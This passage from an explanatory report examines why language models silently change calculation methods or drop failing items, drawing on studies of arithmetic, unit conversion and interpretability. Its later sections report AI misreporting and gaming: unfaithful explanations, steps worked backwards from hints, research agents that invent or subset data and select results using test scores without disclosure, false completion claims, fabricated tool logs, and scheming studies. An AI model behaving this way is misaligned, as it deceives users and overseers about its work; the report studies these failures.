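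The step counts are less reliable because the program that made them counted lines labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and could miss working in any other form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered almost immediately without showing steps, yet it had the highest accuracy, at 60% over the whole test. Missing steps in the visible text are therefore weak evidence that a model didn't do the work.

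Some of the problems were also unreasonably hard. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10^190, and answers had to match the reference to three decimal places. The reference program used Python's ordinary decimal numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, so an exactly correct answer could have been marked wrong. The study included no commercial frontier models, and the strongest open models it tested could have used a calculator in practice.

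### Why one error rate per step doesn't fit

The formula for close carries suggests a simple model of long procedures, in which every step has the same chance of going wrong. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps implies that each step succeeds with probability 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.912, an error rate of 8.8% per step. After 95 steps the accuracy should then be

0.912^95 ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015%

The measured figure of 20% is more than a thousand times higher.

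This doesn't mean that models become more careful as they go along. The 63% and the 20% are averages over very unequal models. Mistral 7B got 1.5% of all the problems right, compared with 60% for gpt-oss-120b. Suppose half of a group of models fail on 1% of steps and the other half fail on 21%:

| Steps | Models failing on 1% of steps | Models failing on 21% of steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
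| 5 | 95% correct | 31% correct | 63% |
| 95 | 38% correct | almost 0% correct | 19% |

Every model in this hypothetical group has a constant error rate, yet the group's averages are close to the measured ones. The weak models fail before the procedures get long, so the average for long procedures mostly reflects the strong models.

Differences between problems have a similar effect. Accuracy was much higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Some problems became easier as they got longer. Numbers between 0 and 1 shrink towards zero when multiplied repeatedly, so an answer of 0 would eventually count as correct to three decimals. Other procedures contain steps that the final answer doesn't use, so a mistake in those steps doesn't change it.

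Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that a constant error rate per output token fits the data badly, even for a single model on a single task. They propose that errors instead come from *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets when a model chooses its next token. In their account, small errors in these weights add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold.

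They derive the accuracy a for a task of length c:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral early. The number r measures the noise per token. The number q is, roughly, how many wrong tokens are plausible alternatives to the right one. The formula treats the accumulated error as having q independent components, each following a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to c. The accuracy is the probability that their combined size stays under the threshold. With q = 2, the formula reduces to

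a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this version, with r = 0.0001, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

If noise accumulates in this way, a short trial is misleading, because a model could repeatedly convert ten rows without error and still regularly fail on a table of two hundred rows.

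Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. The formula fitted almost every combination of model and task well, with r and q adjusted for each one. This only moderately supports the proposed cause, because the fit was about as good when they assumed the noise grows with the square root of the length. They preferred the other version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

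The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they prescribed a single digit-by-digit algorithm, the model's accuracy followed the formula's curve. A change of algorithm between separate sums suggests that a model can have several methods available for the same operation, but it isn't method drift.

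Their rejection of a constant error rate is compatible with the independent carrying errors in *AI-rithmetic*. Bie and colleagues fixed the number of close carries at 15 and looked at where the first error occurred. Both findings hold if the chance of failing at each carry is higher in longer sums. The exact shape of the decline remains unsettled. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fits another curve to sums by four models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

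The noise formula doesn't fit the average over 15 models either. With q = 2 and r chosen to give 63% accuracy at 5 steps, it predicts about 0.3% at 95 steps.

### Conversions between units

Unit conversions usually need only one multiplication, so the length of the calculation matters less than whether the model applies the conversion factor at all. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, generated 3,600 short word problems and reworded them without changing the quantities. In 1,000 cases, the new wording gave the quantities in a smaller unit, but the question still asked for the larger one. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of these problems right in their original form and 69.9% after the change of unit. The other four systems tested scored between 97.1% and 99.9% after the change.

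One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, but then gave the final answer as 3630 metres. The correct answer is 36.3 metres.

Of the model's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. Calculating in the smaller unit and labeling the result with the larger one would produce such errors, but Atta-Duncan warns that one can't tell from the outputs how the model reached its answers.

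The finding is also narrow, because two of the four problem templates produced 253 of the 265 errors. Mistral Small 4 was right 98% of the time on a template about combining volumes. The problems were artificial, and each system answered each prompt once. The test used a compressed version of Mistral with reasoning switched off, so its score is weak evidence about other versions.

Mistral may have done worse because it wrote so little. Its median response to the unit problems was 11 tokens long. The three Qwen systems had medians of 168 to 205 tokens and got at least 99.7% right. They also differ from Mistral in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that working through the conversion caused their higher accuracy.

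Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* because they tested the same models with and without written working. They asked seven open models for GDP per person, food prices and distances between cities, and varied the currency or unit. An answer loses points in proportion to its percentage error, and an error of 100% or more scores zero. The table shows averages for the models with at least 70 billion parameters. The scores for other units are approximate because they are calculated from reported percentage changes.

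| Usual unit for the data | Score in that unit | Other units, answer only | Other units, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 75 | 21 | 75 |
| Kilogram | 54 | 22 | 50 |
| Pound (weight) | 76 | 53 | 69 |
| Kilometre | 73 | 31 | 70 |
| Mile | 92 | 25 | 86 |

The score combines recalling the fact, recalling the conversion factor and multiplying, so a score of 21 doesn't mean that 79% of the conversions were wrong. Answers with large errors also score zero, even when part of the work is right. For example, if a model gives the correct price of rice per kilogram as the price per pound, its answer is 120% too high and scores zero.

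The large models mostly recovered when they could write out their reasoning, so they evidently had the facts and conversion factors but had failed to combine them in a single step. Smaller models recovered much less. Writing out the reasoning made answers about three or four times as expensive (the study's text and table give different figures).

Earlier models did worse on conversions. In *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the ChatGPT of that time got 48% of the English conversion questions right when asked directly and 77% when told to think step by step. The easiest questions were of the form "856 grams = ? milligrams", and the hardest mixed units, as in 4 days 387 hours + 81 days. *NUMCoT* attributes the errors to poor memory for conversion factors, but its results partly contradict this, because adding the needed factors to a prompt with worked examples lowered ChatGPT's score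 from 80% to 76%. Step-by-step prompting also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy at turning English number words into digits, from 100% to 68%.

When someone checks weights against a limit, errors near the limit matter most. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models were less accurate when the quantities were close together. Their errors were systematic and fitted rough rules about the numbers and units better than exact conversion followed by comparison. Such rules would be least reliable in cases like item D in the constructed example, which weighs 50.35 kg against a limit of 50 kg.

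None of these studies measures how often a model changes its conversion factor partway through a table, for example from 0.45359 to 0.45, so the rate is unknown even for the older models. The power-of-ten errors in Atta-Duncan's study are far larger than the error this change causes, and Bui and colleagues asked for only one conversion at a time.

### Medals in mathematics and mistakes in addition

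In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Bie and colleagues mention this at the start of their paper, and add that mathematicians have used language models to find new results and solve open problems. It would be strange for a person who could do this to fail to add two numbers.

Olympiad problems and long addition demand different things from a model, however. The hard part of an Olympiad problem is finding an idea. The proof that follows seldom needs long calculations, and there are usually many ways to word a correct step. Adding two 75-digit numbers requires no such idea, but a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

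Models can also fail to carry out a method they have been given. Raju and Netrapalli gave their three models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Accuracy still collapsed when the models had to list many moves. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small random errors explain this better than a failure of reasoning, which is how earlier researchers had interpreted such a collapse. Their reasons are that the algorithm in the prompt left the models nothing to work out and that the results fitted their formula.

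The conditions also differ, because the Olympiad systems were special versions built for long reasoning, while the addition prompt asked for just the answer. Reports of new theorems describe hand-picked successes, often after many attempts, whereas an error rate counts every attempt at a fixed set of questions.

Networks of this type can in principle add exactly, but Bie and colleagues conclude that the models they tested haven't learned a reliable way to do so from training. The same models can easily write a program that adds two numbers, so access to code removes most of the errors.

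## Why would a model change its method without saying so?

No known study traces a change of conversion factor inside a language model, so explanations of why a model changes its method rely on experiments with other tasks. This section applies those explanations to the weight table, where a model multiplies pounds by 0.45359 in the first three rows and by 0.45 in the fourth. A full explanation would account for why the model switches at the fourth row, why it uses exactly 0.45, why it keeps that value in later rows, and why it doesn't mention the change.

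### The method a model describes and the one it uses

The silence is the easiest part to explain, because a model's account of its method doesn't have to come from the calculation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside one of the company's Claude models when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. In simplified form, they combine like this:

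- 6 + 9 = 15, so the sum ends in 5.
- The sum is somewhere in the nineties.
- The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its answer was right, but its explanation was not *faithful*, meaning that it did not match the computation behind the answer. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance.

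The tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Researchers also need a few hours to interpret the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words, so tracing a whole table of conversions would be slow.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier found a patchwork of rules in four open models. They used short sums such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number fits into a single token. To find the parts of the network that matter, they did the following:

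1. Run the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite the values in one part of the network with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from 158, the right answer, towards 38, the answer to the other sum.

A large shift means the part is important. In Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (roughly 1.5% of a layer) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. A neuron here is a single value that the network computes. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely as answers. Another type responded to sums whose first number is even.

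Each neuron adds a little support for some numbers, and the number with the most support usually becomes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules with no overall procedure. They switched off all the neurons of one type at a time and tested the model on sums that fitted that type's pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer.

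The sums that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons for the wrong sums gave slightly less total support to the correct number. In Pythia, another of the models, such rules appeared early in training and remained the main mechanism to the end.

These results cover only small whole numbers. The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, and they warn that models with one token per digit might work differently. Multiplying 111 by 0.45359 is much harder, and a model might do it differently.

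A model may also compare two weights without converting either. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict the preferences of seven open models from simple cues, such as which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit. For one small Qwen model comparing metric lengths, the direction of these two cues accounted for 76% of the variation in its preferences among close pairs, while the true ratio of the lengths accounted for 2%. Over all pairs, the figures were 82% and 69%. When the researchers altered the internal values that represented the cues, the model's answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that it was using the cues.

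Two quantities counted as "close" here even when one was up to 58% larger than the other. By that standard, every weight between about 32 and 79 kg is close to a limit of 50 kg. A model that immediately answers whether 111 pounds is more than 50 kg may therefore never multiply 111 by anything. If someone asked which factor it had used, it could still name 0.45359, because a human explanation would contain that number.

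But rough rules don't explain the switch well. The results in the three later rows of the table are exactly 0.45 times the weights, which suggests that the model multiplied by 0.45. Overlapping approximations would more likely produce scattered errors, as if the factor were 0.451 in one row and 0.456 in the next. If the model also wrote "111 × 0.45" before the result, that 0.45 would have been part of the input from which it produced 49.95.

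### Familiar values that displace stated ones

The model probably recalled 0.45 from training. Models see common constants and conversion factors many times in training, and can fall back on these values even after a user has replaced them. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) tested this by giving 18 models false values for 15 constants and 16 units. For example, a prompt might redefine π as 4.5, 500 or −10, or swap it with another constant.

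The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for its first digit, the next for π times 3, and the hardest for the Earth's surface area. The researchers counted an answer as *anchored* to the familiar value if it would have been correct without the redefinition.

The table shows how many of 15 answers, one per constant, were anchored when the models answered in their own words. "False value" means the most unrealistic values, such as −10 for π, and "swap" means exchanging constants of very different size. The published percentages convert exactly to these counts.

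| Model | False value, one-step question | False value, multi-step question | Swap, one-step question | Swap, multi-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 4 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

The largest Llama model almost always avoided the familiar value in one-step questions, but used it in 8 of 15 multi-step questions after a swap. This is probably because "What is π multiplied by 3?" names the constant, whereas a question about the Earth's surface area doesn't. The model has to recall the formula 4πr², and may recall the usual value of π with it. A row in a table of weights similarly requires a conversion factor without naming one.

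Larger models were more often anchored on the hard questions, partly because a model can only fall back on an answer it has learned. With the ordinary values, Llama 3 8B got 8 of the 15 multi-step questions right and the 405B version got 11. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 8B model gave 3 anchored answers after a swap and the 405B model gave 8.

Some of these answers are hard to call mistakes. If π is set to −10, the "correct" surface area of the Earth is negative, and a model that ignores the instruction may be giving the more useful reply. Each cell has only 15 questions, so one answer changes a rate by almost 7 percentage points. The study is from February 2025, so its rates describe models that are now old.

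The unit experiments are closer to the weight table. One redefined a kilogram as 900 grams and asked for the weight in grams of a person who weighs 72 kg. The answer should be 64,800, and an anchored model would give 72,000. Stringli and colleagues found that larger models again tended to return to the familiar value, but at lower rates than for constants. They suggest the rates are lower because the usual values of units appear less often in calculations.

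Telling a model to reason step by step did not reliably prevent anchoring. Worked examples of redefinitions helped more, and half of the models had their lowest anchoring rate on the hardest swaps when given these examples. On average, a model's best and worst prompting methods differed by about 16 percentage points.

Both factors in the weight table, 0.45359 and 0.45, are familiar ones for pounds, so the model isn't replacing an unusual value with a familiar one. Its training text probably contains each of them many times. The model may have some chance of writing the shorter one whenever it needs a factor. If that chance were 5% in each row, independent of the others, a 20-row table would have a 64% chance of containing at least one slip (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The 5% is hypothetical, but the example shows that a slip doesn't need a special trigger. This account explains why the new factor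 is 0.45 rather than, say, 0.47, but not why the following rows keep it.

### Losing track over a long output

A model can also lose a value it has been tracking. In 2026, Dai and Fan tested more than a hundred model variants on a simple counting task in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. The prompt contained a list such as "a, a, a, a", and the model had to give the number of letters. The lists got longer until the model's error reached 5%.

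Every model counted exactly or almost exactly up to a limit, which was far below the length of text it could accept. Beyond that limit, accuracy collapsed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, jumped from accurate counts to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Across all the models, wrong answers clustered at multiples of 10 and 100, and the most common was 500.

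Dai and Fan also examined the internal values of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items and later answered 60, and then 100, for lists of many different lengths. Before the model failed, these values rose in step with the count, and the researchers could read the count from them. This pattern disappeared when the correct answers stopped. They compare the mechanism to counting on fingers, because the model has a limited number of internal states and guesses when it runs out.

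For several models, the limit changed when the researchers used a different letter or separator, which suggests that these models don't have one general counter. Reasoning versions often wrote several times as much text with little or no improvement. When GPT-5.4 mini had to solve a reasoning or coding problem while counting, it made larger errors than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length.

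Dai and Fan conclude that the models can't execute even simple learned rules stably. That is a broad claim to base mainly on counting, although they found a similar collapse in a second task, tracking the depth of nested records, where the best model managed 416 matches.

The slip to 0.45 resembles the earlier retreat to round numbers in the wrong counts, but the two errors may have different causes. The wrong counts were often far from the truth, whereas 0.45 is within 0.8% of the right factor. Also, a running count exists only inside the model, while the conversion factor appears in the text of every row that includes the working. A model could copy the factor from the row above even if it had kept no internal record of it.

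Loss over distance would therefore be more plausible if the model printed only the results, or if the rule appeared once at the top of a long document. Panda and colleagues similarly found lower accuracy on long procedures when a step could use values from further back. A slip in row 4 seems too early for this explanation, which would better fit a slip in row 200, particularly if the model was also doing other work, such as sorting the items.

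### Copying from the row above

Once the model has written a row with 0.45, that row becomes part of the input for every later row, and a recent line in the same format strongly influences the next one. This is a good explanation for why the later rows keep the new factor, even if the fourth row got it by chance.

The recorded cases include similar examples. GPT-5 calculated an average song length from its own wrong total, and ChatGPT missed a second answer to the digit puzzle because it reused an incomplete solution. In both cases, the later step was reasonable given the earlier one.

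Anthropic found a related effect when a trick led Claude to begin an answer it should have refused. Internal features that promote grammar and self-consistency pushed Claude to finish its sentence, and it refused only after that. A series of table rows in the same format may have a similar effect, even though there is no sentence to finish.

A stronger claim is that mistakes in the text also make new mistakes more likely, for instance because a text with errors looks like the work of a careless writer. The recorded cases can't show this because none of them is compared with the same conversation without the error. A decline in accuracy over long outputs can't show it either, because the accumulating noise that Raju and Netrapalli propose would cause one even if earlier mistakes had no influence. A proper test would give a model two versions of a half-finished table, one correct and one with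 errors, and compare its accuracy on the next row.

Copying can't explain how the switch began. The three rows before the fourth all contained 0.45359, so copying should have led the model to use that factor again. Whatever produced the first 0.45 had to outweigh the tendency to copy.

### Working towards an expected answer

A model's written steps sometimes depend on a target answer. Anthropic researchers examined Claude's internal activity on an easy problem and a hard one. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step that it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value.

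This is direct evidence that a model can generate steps to fit a result, at least on a problem that it can't solve. The finding that no calculation took place is less certain, because the technique captures only part of what the model computes. The model's behavior in the prime-factor case fits the same pattern. When Halstead and Westover removed a comment implying that the number was prime, o3-mini less often produced a false claim that it had completed a search.

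An expected answer could also have caused the slip in the weight table, but there is little sign that it did. Any factor below 50 ÷ 111 ≈ 0.4505 puts the 111-pound item under the 50 kg limit, and the familiar factor 0.45 is just low enough. There would be good reason to suspect this explanation if the user had said that only two items should be too heavy, but the user gave no such hint. The model also kept using 0.45 for the 130-pound and 150-pound items, where it made no difference to the label.

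In older transcripts, models change method several times, but never clearly to reach an expected answer. Aaronson and Davis (2023), in *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems*, tested GPT-4 on 21 mathematics and physics problems, once with the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and once with a Python tool. "Motivated" in the title describes the problems, not the model's reasoning.

One problem asked how much time an airliner would save by flying from New York to Tel Aviv through a straight tunnel. GPT-4 wrote a Python program that labelled one value as the straight-line distance but calculated it with a formula for distance along the Earth's surface. The result was 9,115 km, slightly more than the 9,100 km GPT-4 had assumed for the ordinary flight. This is impossible, because a straight line is the shortest route between two points, and the tunnel would actually save about 50 minutes. GPT-4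 called the result surprising but kept it, and attributed it to the Earth's bulge at the equator. This differs from changing the method to reach a result, because GPT-4 invented the explanation after it had the result.

In a problem about a journey to the star Proxima Centauri, GPT-4 first assumed a change in speed of twice the speed of light, then 1.98 times the speed of light. Both assumptions led to an impossible answer. GPT-4 announced each change in its assumptions, so this isn't method drift.

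The clearest case of drift in the transcripts involves a minus sign. The question asked for the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, of a positive integer n chosen with probability p = 6/(π²n²). Entropy is minus the sum of p log₂ p over all n, which can be split into two parts:

−log₂(6/π²) + 2 Σ p log₂ n ≈ 0.718 + 1.645 = 2.363

GPT-4's first program included the minus sign but didn't return a number. GPT-4 then rewrote the formula in two parts and dropped the minus sign from the first, which gave −0.718 + 1.645 = 0.927. It didn't mention the change, and nothing suggests that it expected 0.927. Methods may often change after a failed attempt, because a model that starts again has to rebuild its method from memory or from the text so far. In the weight table, however, nothing visibly fails before the fourth row.

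### Tests that could separate the causes

The most likely explanation for the switch in the weight table seems to be that the model writes the familiar 0.45 by chance in one row and then copies it into the rows below. This is a guess based on other tasks, but small changes to the table could test it and the alternatives.

| Possible cause | Change or measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
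| Rough rules instead of multiplication | Divide each result by its weight | The implied factors are scattered |
| A familiar value | Replace the pound with an invented unit of 0.73218 kg | The drift disappears |
| Loss over distance | State the factor again before every row | The drift disappears |
| Copying from the row above | Correct the fourth row by hand and let the model continue | The next row returns to 0.45359 |
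| An expected answer | Remove the 50 kg limit | The drift becomes rarer |

Restating the factor might also stop a familiar value from replacing it, so that test can be interpreted only alongside the one with the invented unit. If the model shortened the invented unit's factor from 0.73218 to 0.73, it would be rounding by habit, since it can't have memorized a factor for a unit that doesn't exist. Each test would also need many runs, because a chance slip often won't appear in a given run.

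### What the findings say about intent

None of these experiments shows a model changing its method in order to mislead someone.

In the counting test, Gemma seems to have been guessing rather than withholding a correct count. Dai and Fan gave it the beginning of a correctly formatted answer and measured how strongly it preferred the true count to other numbers. This preference shrank sharply around the point of failure and sometimes reversed.

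The weight table is different because the conversion factor, 0.45359, is still there in the rows above. In the redefinition experiments, the new value is likewise still in the prompt. But the presence of the value doesn't show that the model departed from it on purpose, since chance or habit would produce the same output.

Claude's false account of 36 + 59 doesn't require a purpose either, if the model learned to calculate and to explain separately. Anthropic describes Claude's answer to the cosine problem as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. That term describes a human attitude, whereas the tracing shows only that Claude claimed a calculation for which the researchers found no evidence. Working backwards from a hint comes closest to purposeful behaviour, but the apparent aim was to agree with the user, and the experiment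 doesn't show that Claude aimed to hide anything.

Researchers could in principle find evidence of a hidden aim. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but they found internal features connected with it. No known study has found anything comparable behind a wrong unit conversion. A user can't settle the matter by asking the model why it switched to 0.45, because its explanation might not be faithful either.

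## Why do failing cases disappear from the output?

Item F, the weight in stones and pounds, could be missing from the constructed table for three reasons. The model may have skipped from E to G without processing F. It may have worked out 59.87 kg correctly and then lost the row while copying its results into the table. Or it may have tried the conversion, failed, and left F out for that reason.

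The user sees the same six rows whichever explanation is correct, so distinguishing between them requires a record of what happened before the final answer, such as the written working or a log of tool calls.

| What happened to item F | What a record of the work would show |
|---|---|
| Never processed | No line of working and no tool call involves F |
| Lost in copying | 59.87 appears in the working or a tool's output, but not in the table |
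| Failed and left out | An error message or abandoned attempt at F, then a table without F |

In the digit puzzle, for example, ChatGPT never reaches the pair D = 7 and E = 8 in its working, which suggests that it never processed those solutions.

In the long procedures that Panda and colleagues tested, the most accurate model often showed no steps, so a missing line of working doesn't prove that the model skipped F. A log of tool calls is more reliable if the software running the tool writes it, but it covers only the work that the model sent to the tool. Even if the log contains an error message for F, the model may have lost the row by accident afterwards. A line in which the model decides to leave F out would be much better evidence of concealment.

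Even without a record, repeated runs can help narrow down the cause. Suppose the table is run 200 times, with F in a different position each time. If the sixth item tends to be missing whichever item it is, the model is probably losing its place in the table. If F is missing wherever it is placed, the use of stones is probably the cause, though this wouldn't show whether the model tried to convert them.

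### Terms lost from long sums

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest examples of items lost in copying. The researchers added between one and six clauses to each of 50 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, so that the final sum had more terms. All ten open models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. They then looked through some of the wrong answers and described the common types of error, giving examples but no counts.

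In a problem about a fruit harvest, the model correctly worked out that the guavas came to 100 kg. It then wrote the total as

400 + 800 + 600 + 700 + 300 + 350 + 200 + 450 = 4000

The guavas are missing, and the sum is also wrong. The listed terms add up to 3,800 kg, or 3,900 kg with the guavas. The omission lowers the total by 100 kg, but the addition error raises it by 200 kg, so the final figure is 100 kg too high. A reader who suspected a missing fruit would expect the total to be too low.

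Another model response listed nine terms that add up to 592. While adding them one at a time, the model counted a 48 twice and reached 640. In a third example, the model calculated 42 pills per week but later used 42 per day, which is seven times too many. That error is closer to method drift than to a dropped case, because the number stays the same while its unit changes without notice.

Zhao and colleagues connect the lost and repeated terms to an odd mistake in much smaller models, which they trained from scratch to sort four numbers. These models sometimes assembled new numbers from pieces of the ones in the list. An error of this type would turn

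1000, 6589, 6682, 9999

into

1000, 6582, 6689, 9999

The output contains four numbers in ascending order, but two of the original numbers are missing. The model made such errors on 6.6% of lists like this one, where the second digits of the middle numbers put them in one order (5 before 6) and the last digits put them in the opposite order (2 before 9). When the second and last digits gave the same order, the rate was 3.6%.

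They attribute this to interference between partial skills that the model learns at the same time, such as comparing digits in each position. They add that the large models may not work the same way. The resemblance is weak evidence for a shared cause, because a model with 10 million parameters trained only on lists of numbers is very different from a chatbot. The small models do show, however, that inputs can disappear even when a model has no failed attempt to hide.

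### A missing column filled with row numbers

A failure can also disappear while every row stays in place. In *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Twiss (2026) described asking several versions of ChatGPT to repair a program. The program couldn't be repaired because it referred to a column that didn't exist in its data table. The useful response is to point out that the column is missing.

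Older versions tended to do that or add a check that would expose the problem. Some newer ones returned code that ran without an error and filled the new column with values based on the row numbers. If a program for converting pounds to kilograms did this, every row would have a value, but row 111 would come out as 50.35 kg whatever the item weighed.

Twiss believes that the main models stopped improving during 2025 and have since got worse, and Twiss sometimes goes back to older versions. The test is too small and narrow to establish a general decline. It uses only one bug, although Twiss reports the same trend in Anthropic's Claude models.

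A forum user called lad, in a thread with TheFogan, agreed that output is getting worse but raised two further objections. The missing column was named "index_value", which a programmer could easily write when they meant the row index, so the newer models may have guessed at a plausible intention. The request also asked for a fix without an explanation, which lad thinks invites a bad solution.

The objection about the name is serious, and a repeat of the test should use a column such as "pallet_weight", for which row numbers are not a sensible substitute. The ban on explanations is a less convincing reason for the difference between versions, because the older models signaled the problem anyway, but newer models may follow such instructions more literally. The same difficulty arises when a user asks for only a table of numbers, which leaves no obvious place to write "conversion failed".

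### Research systems that select their results

Selective omission is easier to study in automated research systems because they keep logs. These systems use language models to plan experiments, run them and write a paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

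In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data in five of its 20 runs. Three of those runs scored 100%, one scored 97.5%, and one scored 80.3%. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change of data.

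Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one run it used a subset and scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%, a difference that could be luck. In the other it invented data and scored only 66%, and the system logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. If that reason is accurate, it dropped the original data for convenience and had no bad result to hide, but the paper still misleads its readers.

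In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which results to pursue and report. Good practice is to choose a method using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. The researchers collected sets of five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, and had each system choose again.

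| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, and influenced The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. This can happen without a model concealing anything, because the designers built a step that picks one candidate and has access to the test results. An ordinary chatbot converting weights has no such step, so the finding would apply mainly to software that produces several tables and shows the user the best-looking one.

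Luo and colleagues also tested how much the logs and code help a model detect flaws. For each of four flaws, including selective reporting, they gave a Gemini model 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The model judged 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, it caught 32% of the flawed projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while its false alarm rate barely changed (25% and 27%). The researchers had inserted some of the other flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

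### False claims of completed work

The output may also include a false claim that all 100 weights were converted when the table has only 91 rows. AI companies now report on such claims in *system cards*, which describe the tests run on a model before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, false claims of having completed a task are less frequent with this model than with its predecessors.

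This is encouraging, but users can't learn from a comparison with older models how often to expect a false claim. Anthropic is also testing its own product, and it acknowledges that its automated audit includes relatively few very long tasks, where a model would probably lose the most cases.

The card describes one incident that resembles a silent counting error. During internal use, someone asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts no human had answered. The model made up a user's name, wrote that this user had congratulated it, and reset the counter to zero. Erratic behaviour of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.001% of the completions the company monitored.

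OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks. That category covers much more than false claims of completion, and a missing row would probably not count as serious. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so finding no admission of an error there is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

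Models can also invent logs of programs that never ran. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models frequently wrote out fake tool calls and results. On prompts that relied on a capability the model lacked, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing things 26% of the time and Mythos Preview 84.8% of the time. So when someone investigates a missing row, it matters whether the software or the model wrote the log.

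Some false claims may be deliberate. Lacsina reports in *AI that lies?* that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research studied *scheming*, in which a model misleads users in pursuit of a hidden goal, and found models that falsely claimed to have completed a task. OpenAI stressed that it had seen no widespread harmful scheming in products such as ChatGPT. A missing row alone is not evidence of scheming, since a model that accidentally lost an item would produce the same table.

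### Does training reward answers that look complete?

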